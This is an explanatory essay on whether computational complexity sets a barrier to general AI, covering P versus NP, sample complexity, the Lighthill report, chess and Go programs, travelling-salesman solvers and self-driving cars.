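# Is there a complexity barrier to general artificial intelligence, and what would count as evidence?

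## What does it mean to say that a complexity barrier blocks general AI?

Artificial intelligence research has produced many programs that do one thing very well. General artificial intelligence (AGI) would be a single system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones. A complexity barrier, if one exists, is a point beyond which the resources needed for more general ability (computing time, memory, training examples) grow so fast that no feasible amount is enough. People who believe in such a barrier often cite the record of narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one task or one family of tasks.

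The Next Web's *Why the leap to general AI still can't happen yet* (2018) gives AlphaGo as an example of narrow AI. This Google program plays the board game Go, though the learning method behind it could serve many purposes. General AI is harder to define. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum essay, requires a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does and as competently. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in education, culture and tools, and because human skill itself fits a rather narrow range of tasks. This objection is a problem for both sides of the debate. Anyone who claims that the resources needed grow explosively as AI becomes more general must be able to measure generality, and there is no agreed scale for it.

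### Size, growth and hardness

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies the resources needed to solve problems. It describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, such as the number of cities on a tour. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays within some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each unit added to n multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ. The table assumes a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

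| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | about 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little when the number of steps grows exponentially. A machine a thousand times faster can handle an n about 32 times larger if a problem takes n² steps, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster machine adds only about 10 to n. A truth table, for example, lists every combination of true and false, so n independent statements need 2ⁿ lines. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the big bang, this computer could not have finished the table for 138 statements, and a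 person holds far more beliefs than that.

The class P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows a fast way to find one. For example, the travelling salesman problem can ask whether a round trip through a set of cities exists that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Checking a given route only requires adding up the distances, but finding the route may be much harder. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for them all. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are intractable, which means solvable in principle but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial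 in n. Nobody has proved this, because it depends on the open question of whether P equals NP.

A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. Ten names can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but a standard sorting method alphabetizes them with at most 25 comparisons. Combinatorial explosion, the multiplication of possibilities as a problem grows, is an obstacle only for methods that have to search through them.

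NP-hardness also describes the worst case, meaning the number of steps needed on the hardest inputs of a given size. The typical case, meaning the inputs that occur in practice, can take far fewer. Searching through every possible tour would be infeasible for the billion-step computer well before thirty cities. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the barrier idea, points out that solvers have handled travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities.

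### Learning from examples

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training data, so there is a second cost to count. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, set out the standard result for a learner that picks a yes-or-no rule from a fixed family. If some rule in the family fits the data perfectly, the number of examples grows in proportion to

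$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the error rate one is willing to accept, and δ is the chance that the learned rule exceeds it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension d measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. If no rule in the family fits perfectly, ε² replaces ε, so getting twice as close to the best rule's error rate takes about four times as many examples.

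Suppose a spam filter looks at 50 yes-or-no features of each message. If it can only add up weights for the features and compare the total with a threshold, d is 51. If it can use any rule, d is 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, because each combination of features could have its own answer. The restriction to weighted sums is an inductive bias, a built-in preference that makes a learner find some patterns more easily than others. The restriction makes learning feasible, but the filter fails when no weighted sum can capture the true pattern.

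The formula covers the least favourable distribution, meaning the one in which different examples occur with the probabilities that make learning hardest. Real data may be easier to learn from. When d is far larger than the number of examples, success is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible.

Even with enough data, finding the rule can be hard. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about neural networks with only two internal units and one output. For these networks, deciding whether any setting of the weights classifies a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, which means both NP-hard and in NP. This too is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how hard training is on the data that engineers actually use. But it shows that a network can be capable of expressing a solution even when there is no reliable way to find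 it.

### Four claims under one name

The phrase "complexity barrier" does not seem to be any particular author's term in the debate over general AI. Winograd (1973), in *Breaking the Complexity Barrier again*, used it at a meeting on programming languages and information retrieval. *Agentic Software* (2026) uses it for large software projects, whose parts can interact in more ways than any programmer can grasp. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, come closest, with a subtitle about excess complexity as a "roadblock" to AGI. The phrase is best treated as a convenient label for at least four separate claims.

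**Running an intelligent system takes too much computation.** On this view, thinking is a search through possibilities, and their number grows too fast for the search to be feasible. Holloway (2023), an engineer and critic of AI, wrote that all AI systems run into this combinatorial explosion and that the problem is "fundamental mathematics". He expected the coherence of ChatGPT's texts to fall exponentially as they grew longer. But as in the sorting example, the number of possible texts is evidence of a barrier only if someone shows that the program must search through them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more carefully that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, which he considered intractable in its general form. This is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event leaves unchanged.

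A related argument concerns how far machines could surpass humans. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs it in eight steps in order to attack it. The argument is that because most real tasks are computationally hard, a better machine would solve only slightly larger problems, for slightly larger rewards, and so would change little. Someone could accept every step and still expect machines to reach human ability.

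**Learning a general AI from data is infeasible.** In this version of the barrier, the finished system might need little computation to run, but no feasible amount of training would produce it. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, another forum essay, argues informally that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, that a large stock of slowly learned skills is no substitute, and that making current systems bigger will not make them learn faster.

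**A mind is too complicated to be modelled.** Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because no model we can make captures a system as complex as a human being. Cherniak's older argument is more modest. He counted about three million items in an adult's mind, two million of them memories of events and the rest words, concepts, facts, goals, perceptual patterns and motor skills. He argued that a program for all this would be huge, tangled and full of shortcuts, and that nobody could reasonably establish that it was the right one. This limits our ability to check a model of the mind, but an engineer who wants a capable machine does not have to show that it copies a human mind. A system could therefore be generally intelligent even if nobody could establish that it matched one.

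**A general AI is too complex for people to design.** *Emotional control* (2011) calls this the "complexity conundrum". An intelligence may only be able to handle less complexity than its own brain contains. If so, people could never understand themselves well enough to build an equal. The paper describes the question as "handwaving". *Existential risk from AI* reproduces Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake", the claim that the science of the mind slows down as it advances. Enough complexity can also have the opposite effect. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that machines that build machines degenerate below a critical size, but that above it the process can become "explosive".

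A recent classification helps to sort these claims. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers autoregressive language models, which produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. He asks what a sceptic must mean by saying that they will never produce language at a human level, and finds five possibilities:

- No computer could do the task at all (it is uncomputable).
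- A computer could do it in principle, but only at a cost that grows too fast (it is intractable).
- The task is tractable, but such models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data.
- The models lack the capacity to represent what the task requires.
- Producing language is not a computation in the first place, so the comparison is a category error.

The running claim is an intractability argument, and the learning claim is a learnability argument. Landgrebe and Smith's version of the modelling claim is closest to an argument from uncomputability or category error. The designing claim doesn't fit naturally in the list because it concerns the limits of the people who build the machine.

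Guerzhoy's first group includes the best-known uncomputability argument, which Roger Penrose drew from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It can be set aside here because extra resources don't help with an uncomputable task at any size, and there is no growth in resource use to measure.

Guerzhoy also distinguishes the claim that uncomputability or intractability sets a limit, which needs a proof, from the conjecture that it may set one. He reads Fodor as making only the conjecture, since Fodor never said that people solve the frame problem exactly and every time.

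Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments reduce to claims about learnability, including some that seem to be about what a network can represent. Yann LeCun, for instance, holds that human-level language requires an internal model of the world, and that language models lack one. Mathematical results on universal approximation suggest that a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, probably including world models. But training on text may not produce a world model. This classification is one author's reading of mostly informal arguments, and he is tentative about where many of them belong. If it is roughly right, much of the dispute is about what can be learned from data, which depends on the learner's inductive bias and on the distribution it learns from. Guerzhoy makes the point about the distribution in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic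 Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), his reply to the one attempted proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned.

### How strong is the claim?

Any of the four claims can mean that general AI is impossible for every machine, that it is impossible for a particular method, or merely that it takes a lot of resources. People switch between these meanings when they argue, but evidence for one often doesn't support another.

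Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar avoid the slide by defining a barrier relative to a class of architectures and a class of tasks. Their simplest case is the perceptron, an early learning machine that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. It cannot compute "exclusive or", the rule that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. To get this right, the machine would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that

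- b < 0 (both inputs off: no),
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 (one input on: yes),
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 (both inputs on: no).

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, which contradicts the last line. No amount of data or computing power would let this network compute the rule. But a network with one more layer computes it easily, so an absolute limit on one method did not limit machines in general.

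Much current scepticism is also about a particular method. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that adding data and processors had failed to produce AGI after investment on the order of half a trillion dollars. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Someone can agree with both and still expect general AI from a different design. The claim about every machine has to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet, so even a long record of failures is weak support for it.

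### What a barrier predicts

Over a short range, a barrier and slow progress can look the same. For n = 2, 3 and 4, n² gives 4, 9 and 16, while 2ⁿ gives 4, 8 and 16. Someone who measured only those three sizes could easily mistake one curve for the other.

When the resources a problem requires grow polynomially with its size, multiplying the resources multiplies the size of problem a machine can solve, but when they grow exponentially, it only adds to that size. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, ten times as many steps raise the largest solvable n by a little over three. A claim that a complexity barrier exists therefore predicts that even large multiples of resources will bring only small, additive gains. If the claim covers every machine, it also predicts that this pattern will continue after researchers change their methods. If a new method breaks the pattern, the barrier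 applied only to the old method.

Even exponential running time is not enough to establish a barrier, because available computing power can grow exponentially too. If it doubled every year, the largest n we could handle in a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps would rise by one each year. So the sceptic also has to say how large an n general AI requires. In the table above, n = 50 takes two weeks and n = 100 is hopeless. Polynomial running time doesn't guarantee that a task is feasible either, because a method that takes n¹⁰ steps would take the same computer about 3,000 years at n = 100.

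For general AI, the quantity that grows should include the variety of tasks as well as the size of each one. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* contrasts two ways a language model could handle this variety. In one, the model's capacity has to grow with the diversity and complexity of the tasks. In the other, the model has a general way of learning, and its capacity can stay constant while it draws on examples in its input, computing time or external memory. If a barrier of this kind exists, each new kind of task should keep requiring at least as many resources as earlier ones, however many the system has already mastered. Slow progress alone would not show such a barrier, because the resources needed per task could still be falling.

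In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a prediction of this sort. They observed that GPT-2, an early language model, failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argued that no model trained on text alone could solve the problem. Its successor GPT-3 could do simple sums. Guerzhoy, who discusses the case, leaves open whether scaling had not yet reached its limit or whether text alone is enough to learn something like a model of the world.

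## Does the failure of narrow programs to scale point to a deeper obstacle?

The usual starting point for belief in a complexity barrier is AI's track record. Again and again, researchers have built a program that worked on a small or simplified problem and then watched it fail on a realistic one. Written out as an argument, the record becomes:

1. AI programs work on small problems.
2. They fail on larger ones, because the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows.
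3. General intelligence means dealing with larger problems still.
4. So a complexity barrier blocks general AI.

The conclusion also depends on a rarely stated assumption that any program, including those nobody has written yet, would run into the same multiplication.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, worried that AI research was not delivering what its practitioners had promised. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) argued that one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had not recognised what the combinatorial explosion implied. He called the explosion "a general obstacle"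 to building a self-organising system on a large store of knowledge, since the number of ways to group the items in the store grows explosively with its size.

In Lighthill's examples, programs that tried to prove theorems by pure logic gained little from faster computers, because the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled the gain. Programs could learn to recognise words from many different speakers only if the vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. Terry Winograd's program, the most admired of the day, could converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table top. But even a slow conversation needed a large computer, and Lighthill expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject. The programs that did work, such as one that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, relied on detailed human knowledge of a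 single field. He found the evidence somewhat encouraging about specialised programs of this kind but "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs".

This comes close to the four-step argument, but Lighthill did not draw its conclusion. He declined to speculate about anything after 2000. He reported the view that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and they did not. His judgements about particular tasks were less accurate. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and he dismissed the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech as "wholly wasted". Phones now do both. The methods of the time had failed, but their failure was weak evidence about what other methods could do.

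The council published the survey with several replies in the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. In one reply, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland agreed that a program with n options at each of r steps has nʳ possible paths, and that no computer can follow them all once n and r are large. But he wrote that AI researchers had known this for years and had developed heuristics in response. These are rules of thumb that cut down the search, though often they no longer guarantee a solution.

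Lighthill objected that programmers supply the heuristics, so the intelligence in the program is theirs. Sutherland thought this irrelevant, because the field was studying how to express such knowledge in a program. Lighthill also doubted that heuristics would be enough for very large stores of knowledge. Sutherland called this doubt "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, but he admitted that nobody could guarantee success either.

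John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, also answered in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning. He conceded that some researchers had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. Almost in passing, he made a stronger point against the argument for a barrier. Any problem solver, human or machine, has to pick out the relevant information from everything else it knows and divide a problem into weakly connected parts that it can think about separately.

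Forty yes-or-no choices that all affect one another give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. If the choices fall into four independent groups of ten, each group has 1,024 combinations, and a program can settle the groups one at a time after checking 4,096 in all. A larger problem or store of knowledge therefore doesn't have to mean a larger search, unless the parts can't be separated or finding the right way to separate them is itself too hard. That second possibility is close to Fodor's worry about the frame problem, and the replies to Lighthill did not resolve it.

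Lighthill had described the central part of AI research as "building robots". Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, answered that robots were test equipment for a general theory of intelligence, much as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics. He did not address the combinatorial explosion directly, but his list of what this young theory had produced included theorems about heuristically guided search and methods for pruning search trees.

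The years after 1973 are hard to use as evidence of a barrier. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, recounts that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, added that trained researchers went abroad because the money had gone. Slow progress in Britain may therefore have resulted from Lighthill's pessimism, so it can't also be used to confirm that pessimism. Michie was replying to Martin Lam, who had argued that the report could not have fulfilled its own prophecy because AI research was worldwide. Lam was right on the question of a barrier, because laboratories in America and Japan kept working and the number of possibilities their programs had to consider grew just as fast.

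### How chess programs got round the explosion

Both sides treated chess as a test. Lighthill noted that after twenty-five years of work the best programs played at "experienced amateur" standard and that masters beat them easily. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would do better by 1978. He lost the bet, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Chess still had as many possible games as when Shannon (1950) estimated the number in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one game every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.) If good chess required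 examining all these games, no machine or person could play it.

Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating who stands better. His evaluation function, which he offered as a rough illustration, amounts to giving each side a score and subtracting Black's from White's. A side's score is

$$200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B+N) + P - 0.5W + 0.1M$$

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns a side has. W is the number of its weak pawns (Shannon listed three kinds separately), and M is the number of its legal moves. If White is a rook up and two pawns down, for example, White is ahead by 5 − 2 = 3 in material. The program evaluates each of White's moves as if Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies lead to values of +1, −7 and −6, so White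 plays the first.

With 35 legal moves a turn, even a shallow search of eight turns, four by each side, reaches 35⁸ positions, or about 2.25 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning can skip many of them without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that White's first move is worth +1, and then finds a reply to the second move that leaves White at −7. The second move can't be worth more than −7, so it is worse than the first, and the program can skip Black's other replies to it. Pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly 35⁴, or 1.5 million, if the program always examines the best moves first, but saves nothing if it examines them in the worst order.

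The growth is still exponential with pruning, which at best doubles the depth that a given amount of computing can reach. The rest of the improvement came from faster machines, better evaluation functions and better choices about which lines to follow. McCarthy thought the choice of lines mattered most, because programs usually went wrong by never examining the right line. He also guessed that master-level play would need a grasp of general patterns, the kind players call chess ideas. Deep Blue got past that level mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second and applying a human-designed evaluation function. McCarthy was right that exponential growth would not stop chess programs, but wrong about what they would need to get round it.

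Go was harder than chess because it offers about 250 moves a turn, so eight turns give about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ positions, and even ideal pruning leaves nearly four billion. Shannon had written down a good evaluation function for chess, but no one could do the same for Go. AlphaGo, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned one instead. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the search followed only the lines of play that they rated highly. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, but its successor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing only against itself. This answers Lighthill's complaint that the intelligence in such programs came from people, at least for games of this kind.

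Perfect chess is still as infeasible as it was in 1950, but programmers have found how little of the tree a program has to examine to beat people. The second premise is therefore true of programs that search exhaustively, but it does not explain why programs fail in general. Board games also suit computers well, because the rules are exact, both players can see everything, and a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs. A program that operates in the open world has none of these advantages.

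### Does success on narrow tasks show progress towards generality?

The successes of narrow programs may be weak evidence against a barrier, just as their old failures may be weak evidence for one. Shannon hoped that work on computer chess would help solve more important problems, and he thought machines that could translate, design circuits, make military decisions and perform logical deduction were possible in the immediate future. Computers now do all of these things to some degree, but mostly with techniques that owe little to chess programs.

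The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that early success at a limited task shows that further steps of the same kind will lead to general intelligence. Similarly, climbing a hill gives someone no reason to think he will reach the sky if he keeps going. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea in his criticism of AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies about AI, and the first was a version of this one, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

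The objection removes one reason for optimism without giving a reason for pessimism, since some first steps do lead to further progress. We can judge a first step by which part of it carries over to new problems. Deep Blue's evaluation function was useless for anything except chess. AlphaZero's learning procedure worked for three games, although each game needed its own training run and the trained chess player could not play Go. By this measure, AlphaZero was a step towards generality and Deep Blue hardly was, even though both played chess at champion level.

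In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, drew a more pessimistic lesson in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He argued that AI researchers had been thinking about general intelligence since the 1950s and had made great progress in narrow areas but very little towards generality, so confidence that general intelligence is feasible should be lower than it was in 1956. He suggested that making an intelligence more general might itself be very hard, and that a generalist might always perform far worse than a specialist built with the same effort. Armstrong set aside the known theorems that no computable system does well in every environment, because nobody needs a system that does.

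He illustrated the idea with a toy model. Give each system a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and let its power be the product of the three. Suppose that the following systems take equal effort to build:

| System | Scores | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist has more power, even though multiplying the scores favours balance. The natural reply is to connect several specialists. If a social specialist and a spatial specialist combined perfectly, they would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposed that they combine badly and score only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205, which is less than the social specialist has alone. He made up all these numbers, so the model shows only that his hypothesis is coherent. He remained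 convinced that general intelligence is possible.

Commenters on the post questioned both assumptions. Wei Dai asked why evolution had not already filled the world with specialised minds if they are so much more efficient, and noted that humans took up chemical engineering and programming before any species had evolved to do them. Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence *is* extremely specialised, and that perhaps a little understanding and planning achieves a lot. Another commenter cited a known method for combining specialists, which weights each predictor and lowers its weight when it errs. Another participant answered that this works when the predictors are all predicting the same thing. In their example, someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has to divide time between courting royal patrons, inspecting ships and testing the crew, and separate experts on each task can't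 settle how to balance them.

Perhaps the most useful comment was the suggestion that the general part of intelligence is a capacity to acquire skills, which produces a specialised module for each new field. If so, a single mind could be both generalist and specialist, and the trade-off in Armstrong's table would not arise in the same form. *General intelligence*, an article on the same site, takes a similar view of people. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while humans can learn to build either without having evolved for it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that general intelligence is "not a unified capacity", and that AI systems will probably combine superhuman ability at some things with failures that few humans would make. If that is right, a system's success or failure in one field is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

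Sceptics who equate general intelligence with the ability to learn quickly can point to AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built to play the war game StarCraft II. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league, in 2019. It first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a human professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. AlphaStar also did not keep learning from its opponents, although they could learn from it. Some top players suspected that this was why its win rate levelled off, since the league is small enough for the same people to play it repeatedly, but the evidence is anecdotal.

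AlphaStar learned too slowly to count as a general intelligence by that standard, but the comparison is weaker evidence for a barrier. It leaves out what human players learned outside the game, such as how to plan, read and recognise objects. It also covers only the resources that one system needed to learn one skill at one point in time, whereas a claim about a barrier concerns how the required resources grow as the skills become more numerous and varied.

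### Self-driving cars

Driving offers a longer record outside games. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as conventional engineering that did better than AI. McCarthy replied that these systems had radio signals to follow and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would be harder, he argued, and driving a car in an uncontrolled environment harder still. Driving is routine for people, yet the situations that can arise on a road have no obvious limit. If the multiplication of possibilities stops AI in the open world, it should show up in attempts to automate driving.

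For many years, the slow progress of driverless cars seemed to point to a deeper obstacle. Executives and engineers predicted widespread driverless cars long before any appeared, and some companies, including Cruise, gave up. By 2025, however, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running driverless taxis in several American cities. That year its researchers published a journal article that compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers and found substantially fewer crashes that caused injuries. The study was not independent, and its comparison is fair only if the human figures come from roads as easy as the ones Waymo chose to serve. Crash rates also measure only part of driving ability, since a car can keep its rate low by refusing difficult journeys.

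The cars still fell short of people in coverage. Waymo's taxis drove only in areas that the company had selected and prepared, and remote staff could help them. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". He thought remote staff were more involved than passengers might expect, though he did not know exactly how much. Two months later, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and the company said they got through thousands. But they also sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that answers came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

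Engineers got these cars to work without listing every possible traffic situation, and chess programs to work without listing every game. So the third premise fails in the form the argument needs. A general system faces more situations than a narrow one, but that makes its search larger only if it has to go through them. The unstated assumption that new methods will meet the same obstacle as old ones has already proved false for chess, handwriting and speech.

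Breadth may still add a difficulty of its own, as Armstrong suspected. One could test this with self-driving cars. If preparing the twentieth city takes much less engineering than the second did, and the cars need less remote help per mile as they meet more kinds of trouble, then the long delay was just slow progress. If each new city takes as much engineering as the last, however many the cars have already learned, then the problem of generality that Lighthill noticed remains, even though his explanation for it was wrong.

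## Does worst-case hardness limit what an intelligent machine can do?

The failures of old programs are weak evidence about methods nobody has tried yet. Complexity theory gives sceptics a stronger argument. If P ≠ NP, then no method, known or unknown, solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. So if intelligent behaviour consists largely of solving NP-hard problems, the limit applies to every machine anyone could build.

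Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has used this idea to argue that some intellectual work is safe from automation. He wrote that theorists have proved that certain problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who extend the boundary of what can be computed "need never fear for lack of work". The AI researcher Toby Walsh drew a narrower conclusion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, partly because even exponentially faster computers cannot keep up with problems whose computational demands grow even faster. Ramez Naam reasoned similarly about machines that design their own successors.

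In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen fills in the steps that such arguments usually leave out:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse. Examples are planning routes, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when the problem size is small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than other agents do.
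4. The reward for solving a slightly larger problem is only slightly greater.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
8. So AI will change little in the long run.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks each of the first five premises is questionable or false. The first two matter most for a barrier to general AI, but they could create one only if they held at the problem sizes that people already handle.

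### The travelling salesman problem in practice

A tour of n cities can start anywhere and run in either direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion tours a second.

| Cities | Different tours | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 15 | about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 44 seconds |
| 20 | about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | about 2 years |
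| 30 | about 4.4 × 10³⁰ | about 140 trillion years |

A better method builds up partial routes. If two partial routes start in the same city, visit the same set of cities and end in the same place, the program can keep only the shorter one, because the order of the earlier stops doesn't affect the rest of the journey. This takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, 30 cities take 16 minutes, but 60 cities take about 130,000 years. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the best known algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

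Solvers nevertheless found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, by proving that they could ignore nearly all the other tours. A simple version of the method relies on the fact that every tour uses two roads at each city. Adding up the distances from each city to its two nearest neighbours, then halving the total because each road has two ends, gives a lower bound on the length of any tour. Real solvers calculate much tighter bounds but use them in the same way. If the bound for a group of tours is longer than a tour already found, the solver discards the whole group. The search ends when no remaining group could contain a shorter tour.

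A solver can also use a bound to measure how good an unfinished answer is. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible tour, a difference of less than 500 metres per 1,000 kilometres. Branwen adds that removing the last fraction of a per cent can take an enormous amount of computing.

Neither result contradicts NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case. A solver that handles one map of 85,900 cities may still get stuck on a much smaller map with an awkward layout. But the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that we can't tell from a hardness result whether someone can solve a particular case, perhaps by exploiting a regularity in it.

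### Other ways round hardness

Random choices sometimes help a program solve a problem, but few theorists expect them to make NP-hard problems easy. They help in testing whether a large odd number is prime, which is not an NP-hard problem. The program runs a quick check using a randomly chosen number, then repeats it with others. If the number being tested is not prime, each check has at least a three-in-four chance of showing this, so twenty checks all miss it less than once in a trillion times.

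Performance on typical inputs matters more than worst-case hardness. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false" can all hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and the problem is NP-hard. Branwen cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program translated a satellite scheduling problem into a SAT problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The program solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without having to undo any choices. Rintanen called his largest examples extreme cases. A random list of conditions with far fewer variables can be much harder, because it lacks the regularities of a real planning problem.

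A program can also gain a great deal by specialising. If all the cities lie on the coast of a round island and distances are straight lines, the shortest tour follows the coast, however many cities there are. Engineers can also change the task, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way. Changing the task does less to support *general* AI, since somebody has to prepare the warehouse first, much as Waymo prepares the areas where its taxis drive.

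Most of these examples also depend on human specialists who found the right shortcut for one kind of problem. A general AI would have to find its own shortcuts for unfamiliar problems, and Branwen's examples don't show how hard that is. They do show that a task's name is not enough to support step 1. Planning is NP-hard as a class of problems, but the plans an agent needs may be easy to find.

Myhrvold's own examples of games that computers had mastered, chess and Go, are hard in just the sense that was supposed to protect mathematicians, as Branwen points out. Strictly, the hardness results are for boards of any size, and people play on only one or a few sizes. Mathematics is no longer a safe example either. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written. According to Computational Complexity, the model had attempted roughly 4,000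 problems, and the company reported full or partial results for 372 families of them. Mathematicians still have plenty left to do, but nobody could have predicted which theorems would be left from a proof that theorem proving is hard in general.

### How fast does the cost have to grow?

Step 2 is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP would establish, because a running time can grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, if a problem took n raised to the power log₂ n steps, our computer, at a billion steps per second, would need about five hours at n = 100, compared with 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

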